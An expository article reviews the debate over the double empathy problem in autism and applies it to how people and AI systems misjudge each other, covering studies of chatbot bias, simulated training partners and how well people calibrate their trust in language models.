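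In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (*Psychological Review*, 2024) criticised the theory on the basis of its "derivation chain", the psychologist Paul Meehl's term for the steps that lead from a theory to data. Researchers need a clear concept, then a valid way to measure it, then a prediction about what the measurement will show. If an early step is weak, a prediction may fail only because researchers measured the wrong thing, or succeed for reasons that have little to do with the theory.

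The three critics object mainly to the use of the word "empathy". Milton wrote of a breakdown in reciprocity but did not adopt an established definition of empathy. In an article for The Conversation, they reserve the word for affective empathy, or feeling what another person feels. They say that many researchers who claim to study double empathy never measure empathy, and that other studies cited as evidence were not designed to test the idea. They call this the jingle-jangle fallacy, which means using one name for different things or different names for the same thing.

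The experiments support much of this. Researchers have counted the details left in a story, timed people describing tangrams and asked students whom they would sit next to, and all of these results now count as evidence about double empathy. Cheang and colleagues, by contrast, measured shared feeling. Under Livingston and colleagues' definition of empathy, that test found no failure of empathy towards autistic people, though it used only four narrators.

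Some papers also claim more than the evidence supports. *What do new findings about social interaction in autistic adults mean* (Davis and Crompton, 2021) cites the 2016 triangle experiment as showing that non-autistic people read autistic people's mental states less accurately than autistic people do, but both groups did about equally badly with autistic people's films. The paper makes a similar comparison from the films of people reacting to jokes and compliments, but that study had no autistic observers.

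Other criticisms are less convincing. The critics in The Conversation suggest that spending time with people unlike oneself can increase empathy, which they say the theory does not predict. But Milton thought that non-autistic people who were close to an autistic person had reason to learn about autistic people, so he would presumably expect contact to help. The critics also object that the research relies on people's own reports rather than evaluation by experts. Participants can judge whether a conversation felt comfortable at least as well as an expert can, although their reports cannot show that they understood each other.

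Livingston and colleagues advise against using the theory in clinics until it is better established. They say some doctors and researchers already claim that health professionals in general cannot understand patients with social difficulties. A clinic that believed this might assign autistic patients to autistic therapists, hoping they would read the patients more accurately, but the experiments give little reason to expect that. Training staff to ask patients what they mean is much safer, because it should help whatever the cause of the misunderstanding.

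### The defence of the hypothesis

Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, replied in the same journal that the deficit account has the same faults. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. Many measures of empathy also depend on non-autistic ideas of how an empathetic person behaves. If a researcher treats eye contact as a sign of concern, many autistic people will score low whatever they feel, because unusual eye contact contributed to their diagnosis. Using those scores to show that autistic people lack empathy is circular.

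This objection is strong against some empathy questionnaires and ratings of behaviour, but weaker against tests whose answers researchers can check, such as the Sally and Anne task or the Ghent experiment on guessing thoughts. If the deficit account and Milton's account both rest on a vague idea of empathy, researchers should not treat either as the default.

Bollen and van Grunsven argue that if the two hypotheses are equally shaky, researchers should choose on ethical grounds and work with the more respectful one. Calling someone unempathetic criticises their character, whatever a psychologist means by the word. They argue that the deficit account has encouraged people to discount what autistic people say about their own lives, and has helped to justify attempts to cure autism. They also connect it with applied behaviour analysis, an intensive therapy that many autistic self-advocates say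 damaged their self-esteem.

Ethical concerns can reasonably influence which questions researchers study and how much evidence they need before saying that a group lacks empathy, but only evidence can show whether autistic people read one another more accurately. Autistic people deserve respect whether or not the mismatch account is right. The autistic raters' success in the Cambridge study is a good reason to stop saying that autistic people lack empathy, even if autistic people turn out to have no advantage in reading one another.

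The two sides also address different questions about mental health. Livingston and colleagues wrote that there is no causal evidence linking the double empathy problem to mental health problems in autistic people. Bollen and van Grunsven replied by pointing to the history of describing and treating autistic people as deficient. That history is relevant to whether the label does harm, which is a separate question from whether frequent misunderstandings in conversation make people ill.

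Milton has answered that the idea came from sociology, which is a fair defence of the 2012 paper. But a claim about how well one group understands another can be tested, whichever discipline it comes from.

Milton and two colleagues had already narrowed the claim in 2022, writing that autistic strangers will not automatically connect "any more than two random non-autistic people would" (quoted in Reed and Vogus, 2026, *All the workplace is a stage*). In a 2026 reply to the critics, Kilgallon, Botha and colleagues, including Milton, accuse them of ignoring this. The narrower claim allows that some pairs of autistic people will not understand each other. It still suggests that autistic pairs should on average do about as well as non-autistic pairs and better than mixed ones, so experiments that compare those averages are a fair test.

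### Masking as an answer to failed predictions

Bollen and van Grunsven say that poor understanding between autistic people does not necessarily contradict the double empathy hypothesis. Autistic people grow up learning the majority's rules of behaviour and may keep masking around one another, which could hide an advantage in understanding people of their own neurotype.

Unless researchers measure masking, it could explain any result. The double empathy hypothesis predicts that autistic pairs will communicate well, but if they don't, the result can be attributed to masking. After the larger chain study failed to replicate the poorer performance of mixed chains, Crompton and colleagues suggested that masking might instead explain why autistic people had communicated so well with non-autistic partners.

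Researchers could test whether masking hides the advantage by measuring how much people mask. If it does, the advantage should be largest among autistic people who mask least, and it should grow as two people relax. If even people who hardly mask show no advantage, masking is not what hides it. The available evidence gives this explanation little support. Most people in the larger chain study knew which kind of chain they were in, so many of those in autistic chains had less reason to mask, but autistic chains still passed on no more than mixed ones. Masking is also unlikely to explain the results of the preference study, because the guessers saw only ratings of foods and activities, and autistic adolescents would have had to mask their preferences in those ratings.

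The masking reply therefore leaves the hypothesis falsifiable, provided that its defenders are willing to measure masking and accept the result. Bollen and van Grunsven are not entirely willing, and suggest that empathy may be too complex to reduce to numbers. If so, experiments could not be evidence against the deficit account either, and it is hard to see why the brain recordings they cite should support the double empathy hypothesis.

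### The dispute over theory of mind

In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) argues that researchers should abandon both the strong version of the deficit account, which holds that autistic people lack a theory of mind, and the weak version, which holds that they often have difficulty with it.

The strong version is easy to refute, because failing theory-of-mind tasks is neither universal among autistic people nor unique to them. Some autistic children passed the test in 1985, and LaCroix's 2023 draft of the paper lists later studies in which 85%, 45% and 10% of autistic participants failed such a task. Children who have a language impairment but no social disability also fail these tasks.

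These facts do not refute the weak version, because it is a claim about an average. LaCroix's case against it depends on whether the tests measure theory of mind at all. LaCroix writes in *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026), a summary for Durham University, that people's results are not consistent from one test to another, and that vocabulary often predicts them better than whether someone is autistic. The 2023 draft adds that some false-belief questions have difficult grammar, with one clause inside another, as in "Where does Sally think the marble is?" The question in the 1985 study, about where Sally would look for her marble, has no such clause, so this difficulty cannot explain the study's result.

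LaCroix then borrows an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme "degenerating" if its supporters keep changing it to accommodate failures and it no longer leads to new discoveries. When autistic people passed a test, LaCroix says, researchers called the test too easy and made a harder one. They also stretched "theory of mind" to include eye contact and social motivation. LaCroix concludes that the programme has become pseudoscience. By the same standard, the double empathy hypothesis would be degenerating if its supporters attributed every failed replication to masking.

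Simon Baron-Cohen replied with 15 co-authors, including Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, who had written the 1985 paper with him. *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?* (Baron-Cohen, Radecki and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that LaCroix ignores "a staggering number of meta-analyses", which pool the results of many studies. They say these analyses, covering more than 40 years of research, show that autistic people on average have "degrees of disability" in theory of mind.

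In an older paper, *Meta-Analyses Comparing Theory of Mind Abilities of Individuals with Autism*, Yirmiya, Erel and colleagues found impaired theory of mind performance in both autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities. This supports the claim that autistic people have difficulty on average, but not that the difficulty is specific to autism.

A few studies with no group difference cannot outweigh a large body of research that finds one, as Baron-Cohen and colleagues argue. But pooling studies only removes errors that differ from one study to the next. If a large vocabulary helps on most of the tests, a meta-analysis will precisely estimate a mixture of theory of mind and vocabulary. Davis and Crompton also point out that the tests are about the mental states of non-autistic people, so autistic people's low scores are also consistent with the mismatch account.

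Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico (2026), in *Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?*, agree with LaCroix and give this kind of ambiguity, which philosophers call underdetermination, as one reason the theory has lasted so long.

"Pseudoscience" is still too strong, because both teams risked being wrong. Baron-Cohen's team in Cambridge could have found a deficit and did not, while the Ghent team expected a same-group advantage and found a general difficulty. "Degrees of disability" is also a much more modest claim than the 1985 paper's claim that autistic children as a group "fail to employ a theory of mind". Scientists are supposed to weaken a claim when the evidence against it accumulates, though LaCroix might call that moving the goalposts.

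### How an average difficulty and mutual misreading can both be true

Suppose a man with slight hearing loss moves to a region where people speak an unfamiliar dialect. His hearing loss makes him miss some words no matter who is speaking. He and his neighbours also misunderstand each other because their dialects differ, even though the neighbours hear well. A hearing test would detect his hearing loss but not the neighbours' difficulty understanding him. Someone who listened only to the neighbours' complaints about his accent might never discover the hearing loss.

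Autistic people may on average find it harder to infer anyone's thoughts, and autistic and non-autistic people also misread each other because they differ. Tests with dolls or written stories are more likely to detect the general difficulty, while live conversations leave more room for misunderstandings caused by those differences. Baron-Cohen says in The Transmitter's *Double empathy, explained* that Milton's theory is not necessarily incompatible with older theories, because it draws attention to both sides of an interaction.

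A group's average difficulty is also a poor guide to any one person. If autistic people averaged half a standard deviation below non-autistic people on a test, and both groups' scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 31% of autistic people would still score above the non-autistic average.

A mismatch between people may also lead to an individual deficit, or the reverse. A child who often misreads other children, and whom they often misread, may end up with fewer friends and less practice in understanding people. An adult's apparent deficit may therefore have begun partly as a mismatch, or a small deficit may have grown into a large mismatch.

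### Shared expectations

This gradual divergence is central to the dialectical misattunement hypothesis, which Dimitris Bolis, Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues proposed in 2017. It draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and corrects itself when it is wrong. In a conversation, each person predicts what the other will do. People with similar expectations make fewer errors and adjust quickly, while people with different expectations keep surprising each other. Davis and Crompton explain that these errors should accumulate, widening the gap between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating as children grow up.

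*Interpersonal attunement in social interactions* compares an autistic person's situation to that of someone of average height in a world where most people are over three metres tall. Even sitting on a restaurant chair would be difficult, though nothing is wrong with the person or the chair. The paper also predicts that interactions between similar people will appear smoother, but that the most effective pairs will be those who are well attuned to each other, whether or not they are similar. An autistic and a non-autistic person could therefore do well together if they have learned to adapt to each other. However, the paper limits the prediction about smoothness to "certain scales", which leaves some room to explain away results that contradict it.

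Some of the evidence comes from friendships. Bolis, Lahnakoski and colleagues (2020), in *Interpersonal similarity of autistic traits predicts friendship quality*, gave questionnaires to 67 pairs of non-autistic people. Pairs with more similar levels of autistic traits rated their friendships higher, and each person's own trait level did not fully explain this. A later study of Chinese adults, *The double-edged sword of autistic traits*, suggests that feeling similar to one's friends matters more for loneliness than having friends at all. Almost 94% of participants had at least one close friend, but those with higher levels of social autistic traits were still lonelier.

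However, people may like those who resemble them without reading them any better. *Evidence of partner similarity for autistic traits, systemizing, and theory of mind* found that romantic partners tend to have similar levels of autistic traits, regardless of how long they have been together. This suggests that people choose similar partners rather than becoming more alike over time, although the correlations were significant only in unmarried couples. None of these studies measured whether friends or partners knew what the other was thinking.

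Shuyuan Feng and colleagues at Tianjin Normal University tried to separate compatibility from general friendliness. A person may rate a conversation highly because they rate everyone highly, or because everyone likes the partner. According to PsyPost's *Brain scans reveal how people with autistic traits connect differently*, the researchers put people in groups so they could use a social relations model, which estimates these influences separately. Suppose the average rating in a group is 5 out of 10, Li usually gives 1 point more than average, and Chen usually receives half a point more. Li would then be expected to give Chen 6.5. If Li gives Chen 8, the other 1.5 points reflect something particular about how Li responds to Chen. Studies of accuracy can make a similar separation by comparing all four combinations of observer and target.

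Feng's team also used hyperscanning, which records activity in several people's brains at once, in this case by tracking blood oxygen with near-infrared light. Kamp, Bolis and Schilbach (2025), in *Understanding and explaining differences across minds in social interaction*, report that synchrony between two people's brains depended on how similar their autistic traits were. Groups with many autistic traits also synchronised in different brain regions from groups with few. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but having many autistic traits is not the same as being autistic, and people whose brains synchronise may still misread each other.

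Kamp and colleagues describe another study, of borderline personality disorder rather than autism, in which patients' brain activity was less closely linked to that of healthy partners. The link returned once the patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder. A patient who has recovered may both function better and resemble the partner more, so the finding fits either a deficit in the patient or a mismatch between the two people.

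Evidence from movement is mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite research in which autistic pairs moved in time with each other more than mixed pairs did. In *Moving Together*, a study of children, autistic pairs synchronised at least as well as non-autistic pairs in both activities. But within each group, pairs with similar levels of autistic traits did not synchronise better than dissimilar ones. The study had no mixed pairs, so it could not test whether children synchronise less well with a child of a different neurotype.

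### Practice with autistic people

A simpler explanation is that people best understand the kinds of people they have met most often. If 1 in 45 adults is autistic, then anyone, autistic or not, who gets to know 450 adults at random will meet about 10 autistic and 440 non-autistic people. Bollen and van Grunsven therefore argue that neither group gets much chance to learn how autistic people express themselves.

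*The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, a summary by the London autism research centre CRAE of a 2025 paper by Long, Catmur and Bird, describes their "Mind-space" framework, which explains why practice might matter. According to the framework, people infer someone's thoughts partly from what kind of mind the person has. To predict whether a friend will forget an appointment, for example, it helps to know how much people's memories vary and how good this friend's memory is. Someone who has met few autistic people will have a poor idea of how autistic minds vary. If autistic people also vary more than non-autistic people, as the preference study suggests, learning the range will take even more experience.

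Practice can explain why autistic people often show no same-group advantage, which similarity alone cannot easily explain. But it does not explain why, in Ghent and in the triangle experiment, autistic observers read non-autistic people less accurately than non-autistic observers did. Those results need an additional explanation, such as a general difficulty reading people or the effect of moving differently.

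The best test of whether inexperience causes misreading would be to compare how well people with different amounts of experience understand autistic strangers. If it does, parents and teachers of autistic children should do better than other non-autistic people, and autistic people with many autistic friends should do better than those with none. Bollen and van Grunsven acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether practice helps non-autistic people understand autistic strangers. Knowing one autistic person well may not be enough, because other autistic people may be very different.

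### Majority norms between autistic people

Reed and Vogus offer a different reason why autistic people may misunderstand each other. They argue that autistic people at work follow non-autistic norms even with autistic colleagues, because breaking those norms has had bad consequences for them. They call this "performative relationality". It is close to masking, but they emphasise how each person's performance looks to the other.

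They illustrate this with an experience that Reed, who is autistic, had at work. Before an important annual meeting, she and an autistic colleague had to find out why figures on a shared dashboard did not match the company's results. Reed had learned that meetings go better if she is warm at the start, so she made small talk. Her colleague gave one-word answers and went straight to the problem, perhaps because he was afraid of saying something wrong. She thought he was dismissive, and he may have thought she was inefficient and accusatory. In their interpretation, both were trying to meet the same workplace's standards but had learned different ways to do it.

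Reed and Vogus acknowledge that the story is an illustration and that they can only guess at the colleague's motives. The story would also make sense if neither person were autistic, since talkative and terse colleagues annoy each other in most offices. The Transmitter suggests almost the opposite, that autistic people may get on well with each other because they care less about conventions such as taking turns in conversation, and so mind less when someone breaks them. Both could be true if autistic people relax these standards among friends but not at work.

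Reed and Vogus say that if autistic people still misunderstand each other when there is little pressure to follow majority norms, performative relationality should not be the main explanation. They propose experiments that change the norms and measure whether understanding improves. But they say that performing may become a habit that continues even when both people know they are neurodivergent. A short experiment might then fail to change it, so researchers would need to check that participants had stopped performing.

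### Stigma

Stigma could make people misread each other even if their ways of communicating were compatible. A non-autistic person who expects an autistic person to be self-centred may not look for another explanation, as Heasman and Gillespie suspected of some relatives. An autistic person who expects rejection may say less, which gives the other person less information to interpret. *Applications of identity-based theories to understand the impact of stigma and camouflaging* reviews theories of social identity and argues that researchers should treat the poor mental health of many autistic people as partly a result of their interactions with non-autistic people.

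Beliefs about whether a partner is autistic seem to matter. In the artificial-language game, autistic participants copied a program's wording more when it was presented as autistic. But students formed worse impressions of autistic strangers even when they didn't know the strangers were autistic, and disclosure often improved such impressions. Prejudice against an unusual manner can explain this, but not a stereotype attached to the word "autistic".

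It is also unclear how many autistic people expect rejection. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism reports research by Noah Sasson in which autistic people tended to overestimate how positively others would see them. Stigma explains dislike and discomfort better than it explains errors. It does not easily explain why autistic observers in Ghent, who did not know that anyone in the films was autistic, guessed thoughts less accurately.

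### An experiment to separate the explanations

A difference in neurotype usually comes with different expectations, less practice and some stigma, so comparing matched and mixed pairs cannot separate these causes of misreading. Researchers would have to vary them independently.

Researchers could start by filming about 50 autistic and 50 non-autistic people, each in one conversation with an autistic partner and one with a non-autistic partner. They would ask half of the participants to behave as they would in a job interview, and tell the other half that nobody expected small talk, eye contact or quick replies. Afterwards, all the participants would report what they had been thinking and how much they had masked. They would also say what they expect in a conversation, such as how long a silence can last before it becomes awkward.

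New autistic and non-autistic observers would then practise for several weeks by guessing people's thoughts and seeing the right answers. They would be randomly assigned to practise on either autistic or non-autistic people, because a comparison of parents with other adults could not rule out that people who are good at reading autistic people spend more time with them. Finally, the observers would watch people they had not seen before and answer the same questions about conversation. Half of them would be told each person's neurotype.

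| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| General deficit | Autistic observers are less accurate with everyone, whatever their practice |
| Shared expectations | Observers are more accurate with people whose answers about conversation resemble their own, even after equal practice |
| Practice | Observers of both neurotypes read new autistic people better if they practised on autistic people |
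| Majority norms | Autistic observers read autistic people better in the relaxed conversations between two autistic people |
| Stigma | Knowing the person's neurotype changes observers' guesses, although the film is the same |

Several of these results could occur together, and the experiment could estimate how much each cause contributes. If the relaxed instructions made no difference, the experiment would be less informative about majority norms, because a few sentences from a researcher may not undo decades of habit. Participants' reports of how much they masked would help show whether the instructions had worked.

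## What the findings suggest about people and AI systems

Some autistic people already use AI systems to help them communicate with non-autistic people. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which autistic people preferred a chatbot to a colleague for help with communication at work, because the chatbot was more convenient, neutral and private. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from huge amounts of human writing. If much of that writing blames misunderstandings on autistic people, the chatbot's advice may do the same.

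People may also misread AI systems, because an AI system arguably differs from a person more than any two people differ from each other.

### How ChatGPT portrays an autistic student

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play all four college students in a group with an assignment due at five o'clock. In each of 120 simulations, one student's description included the word "autistic", and the other three students knew this. Each student had the autistic role in 30 simulations. After every conversation, the model answered questions from the point of view of each student who had taken part.

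When the model answered as a non-autistic student, it reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with the autistic student and 43% of those with another non-autistic student. Other questions were directly about the partner's neurotype.

| | Non-autistic students, about the autistic one | Autistic students, about a non-autistic one |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the partner differently because of neurotype | 77% | 39% |
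| Had difficulties because of the partner's neurotype | 35% | 76% |

The model's answers mentioned difficulties with autistic partners less often when the question named autism as the cause (35%, compared with 58% when it did not). This may be because developers train chatbots to avoid disparaging groups of people, but the researchers did not test this. The simulated autistic students rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10 and hardly noticed being treated differently (2.2 out of 10), although the other simulated students usually said they had treated them differently.

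In the written answers, non-autistic students offered patience, reassurance and help, and autistic students were grateful. The model wrote that noise and a messy table might overwhelm an autistic student, but wrote nothing similar about non-autistic students. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as "socially dependent", and that this fits the deficit account.

The written answers support that conclusion better than the percentages do. Real autistic people may also find mixed groups harder than non-autistic people do, as the experiment with Jenga towers suggested, so a higher rate of difficulty is not necessarily a bias. The study had no answers from real people for comparison. The researchers also didn't try adding a different word, such as "shy", to one student's description, so some of the effect may come from singling out one member of the group. They analysed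 only the answers to the questions, not how the students behaved in the conversations. The model might describe autistic people in this way and still treat an autistic user like anyone else. Newer models may give different answers.

Park and colleagues propose building the double empathy problem into language models. A model that mentions an autistic person's preference for clear instructions would also mention that non-autistic people often rely on hints. When a misunderstanding arose in a chat, the model would invite the sender to rephrase and the receiver to ask a question. Both ideas should help whatever caused the misunderstanding. But a chatbot that told users autistic people read one another better would be presenting a disputed claim as fact.

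It also matters whose behaviour developers have in mind when they try to make a machine seem human. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who make human-like robots and chatbots, notes that autistic people have largely been left out of robot design, and that robots often reproduce dehumanizing stereotypes as a result. A system that seems natural and friendly to its makers may simply follow non-autistic manners.

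### Practising on a simulated partner

Most training in communication across neurotypes tries to change autistic people. Two teams have instead built programs for non-autistic people to practise with. In NeuroBridge, the user chats with a character who takes language literally. The user writes a message, and the program offers three versions of it, two of which could cause a misunderstanding. For example, the character could answer "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?" with a plain "yes", but not "What methods can be used?" If the user picks an ambiguous version, the character asks what they mean and the program explains the problem. Other exercises involve figures of speech, emoji and remarks that sound blunt.

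Three autistic advisers reviewed the program during its development, and 12 non-autistic people at Tufts University then tried it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants agreed that it had helped them recognise communication differences (5.8 on average) and would influence how they talked to autistic people (5.6). But the researchers surveyed them only after they had used it and had no comparison group, so the ratings cannot show how much anyone changed. Most participants got better at choosing the recommended message when a similar exercise came up again, which shows that they had learned the program's rules, but those rules may not suit a particular autistic person.

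Some participants also drew the wrong lesson. One thought the character's understanding of text was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Several called the program the closest they had come to talking with an autistic person, and most thought it portrayed autism accurately. To avoid the language model's biases, Haroon and colleagues had left autism out of its instructions and given it examples of literal replies instead. They worry that people, especially those who know little about a disability, may too readily accept an AI system's portrayal of disabled people.

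Some participants in the emoji exercises thought a thumbs-up or a flame was too simple for anyone to misunderstand, while the autistic advisers said even simple symbols can be confusing in some contexts. This could be a small example of the misjudgement that Milton described. But participants also complained that the program added crystal balls and aliens that would puzzle anybody.

*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) did use a comparison group. Thirty non-autistic adults chatted with "Alex", a simulated autistic partner. In the scenario, the participant has just spoiled Alex's Friday pizza night by bringing home Thai food. Half the participants had only the chat. The other half also saw a bar showing Alex's stress, suggestions for what to say next and, whenever the stress rose sharply, an explanation of what Alex might be feeling.

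The group with coaching finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11 for the group without coaching (p = .03). That is 27% fewer turns, although Tang and colleagues report 37%. They may have calculated the difference as a percentage of 8 instead of 11. Alex's final stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

The shorter conversations are weak evidence of better understanding. The program lowered Alex's stress when it classified a message as validating, offering options or allowing for sensory needs, and the coach recommended those same kinds of message. Users could therefore do well by following the coach's advice without understanding why Alex was upset. The researchers checked the stress scores against two human raters' judgements, but not against what autistic people reported feeling.

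Participants also rated their agreement with two statements before and after the chat, including that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale with coaching and rose by 0.30 without it (p = .02 for the difference). The rise suggests that a difficult conversation with no explanation might make people more inclined to blame the autistic partner. But the coached group had just read several messages encouraging them to see Alex's side, so they may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The study also had only 15 people per group and used a single scenario.

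None of these three studies measured whether anyone understood real autistic people better. Park and colleagues had no human participants, and the other two teams tested people on simulated partners. People's ratings of their own progress are a poor substitute. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a larger study of people who practised supportive conversations, found that 968 participants' ratings of how empathetic they were barely predicted how well they expressed empathy. Participants also rated their own performance higher than the language models that scored it did. A better test of NeuroBridge or NeuroWise would have users guess the thoughts of filmed autistic strangers before and after the training, and compare their results with those of people who had spent the same time practising on real films.

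### The argument from difference

*Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (2022) describes a two-way process in which people form an idea of an AI system from its output, while the system interprets them from what they type. Either interpretation may be wrong, and research on the double empathy problem suggests a reason to think both often will be.

1. The more two minds differ, the less accurately each predicts the other.
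2. AI systems differ from people more than people differ from one another.
3. People and AI systems will therefore misjudge each other, probably more than autistic and non-autistic people do.

The human evidence only partly supports the first step. Non-autistic people clearly form worse impressions of autistic strangers, but accuracy does not reliably fall in mixed pairs. The larger chain study found no such drop, and autistic observers in Ghent had no same-group advantage. In the preference study, the main difficulty seemed to be that autistic adolescents varied more. If this variation matters more than how different two people are, it is more useful to ask how consistently an AI system behaves than how strange it is.

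A language model differs from a person in how it is made, since it has no body and no childhood, but its behaviour can still resemble a person's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered 71% of everyday reasoning questions correctly, and the same questions tended to be hard for both people and language models. Small changes in wording could make either of them fail. Two of the most advanced models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, did better than people (90% and 87%), but their pattern of right and wrong answers was less like people's.

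Models may therefore become less like people as they improve, and their developers' training choices can have the same effect. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Psych-201, a set of tests that its creators used to compare models' behaviour with people's. They found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, made models from several families behave less like people.

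Similar answers can also come from different processes. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was better than people at judging mental states from photographs of eyes when the faces were upright, but worse when the faces were upside down. Its errors on upright faces resembled human ones, but on upside-down faces it made consistent mistakes of a different kind. Someone who had seen only the upright results might have expected GPT-4o to handle upside-down faces about as well as a person.

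AI systems also differ from one another. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found marked differences between models in reasoning about what one person thinks another person is thinking. Familiarity with one chatbot may therefore be of limited help in understanding another.

However, an unfamiliar system can still be predictable. A pocket calculator works nothing like a human mind, but anyone can predict that it will add correctly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the researchers used some of a model's responses to predict others, such as its probability estimates from its decisions. This worked better for more capable models, which also behaved more consistently across settings. As models become more capable, they may therefore become easier to predict even as their patterns of error become less like those of humans. But these predictions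 came from a statistical method given many examples, while an ordinary user has only a few conversations and their own intuition.

### How well people predict AI systems

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge what else it can do. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task.

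For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did generalize, they did so much as they might with a person. A wrong answer about chemistry lowered their expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not change their expectations for arithmetic. This can mislead people, because abilities that occur together in a person may not occur together in a model. Llama-2, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem.

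Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets only correct answers. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A third of its answers are wrong.

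Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. They trained a small language model on the survey answers to estimate what people would expect, then compared its estimates with the performance of eight larger models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

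The differences between models were small, though. With the heavier penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, Alpaca, scored 0.392. On questions that the model later got wrong, people would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca about 61%. People placed too much confidence in all eight models, and barely more in GPT-4. The score also does not account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes.

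In the first of two experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In a made-up example from the paper, a model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but a reader of its fluent explanation is 95% sure the answer is correct.

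Each set of estimates was scored by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored about 0.59 or 0.60 with each model, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

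A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People responded sensibly when an explanation began with words like "I am not sure", so the problem was partly that models seldom expressed doubt when they should have.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, at least on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had chosen questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have seemed overconfident.

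Neither study asked people to judge human answers for comparison. Most participants in the second study lacked specialist knowledge, so a confident physicist who was wrong might have fooled them just as easily. The results therefore show that people misjudge AI systems, but not that they do so because the systems are unlike them. Many older autism studies left out a similar comparison.

Not everyone treats a chatbot like a person. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research in which users expected an AI assistant to follow rigid rules or look up answers in a database. It also describes people who blamed the model's limits for failures caused by how they had worded a request, which could lead them to expect too little of it. People can therefore underestimate AI systems as well as overestimate them, although *Position* (2026), a paper that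 calls for more tests of how AI systems behave, says people often overestimate what these systems can do.

Even an AI system's account of its own reasoning can mislead readers about what it will do next. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) warn in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* that this text is often unfaithful when read as ordinary language. They trained programs to predict a model's future behaviour from its written reasoning, using many examples of what the model had done. These programs were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without such training.

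The untrained readers were themselves language models, so this does not show how people would have done. Still, being a language model was not enough to read another one well, just as being autistic did not reliably help people read autistic strangers. The trained programs did better because they had learned from the particular model's record, which fits the explanation that reading others well comes from practice.

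### How well AI systems predict people

AI systems can be good at judging what people feel. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of people telling emotional personal stories. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, who either read the transcripts or watched the original videos. This resembles the Cambridge study of autistic and non-autistic storytellers, except that the models had only the words. Since facial expressions could not have misled them, it would be worth testing whether they also do well with autistic storytellers whose faces observers find hard to read.

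Accuracy of this kind is different from sharing a feeling. Critics of the double empathy problem, writing in The Conversation, suggest exploring whether machines "truly empathise" by seeing how accurately they interpret people's brain waves, but that test would measure only accuracy.

Models can also predict how groups of people will behave. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and asked GPT-4 to simulate how people would respond in each condition. The team then compared the simulated differences between conditions with the real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people, even for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, but it tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. In a commentary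 on the study, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns against confusing predicting people's responses with understanding people.

Predicting one person is harder. Researchers have built "digital twins", models that use a person's answers to many questions to predict how that person will answer new ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 would be perfect. Twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2.

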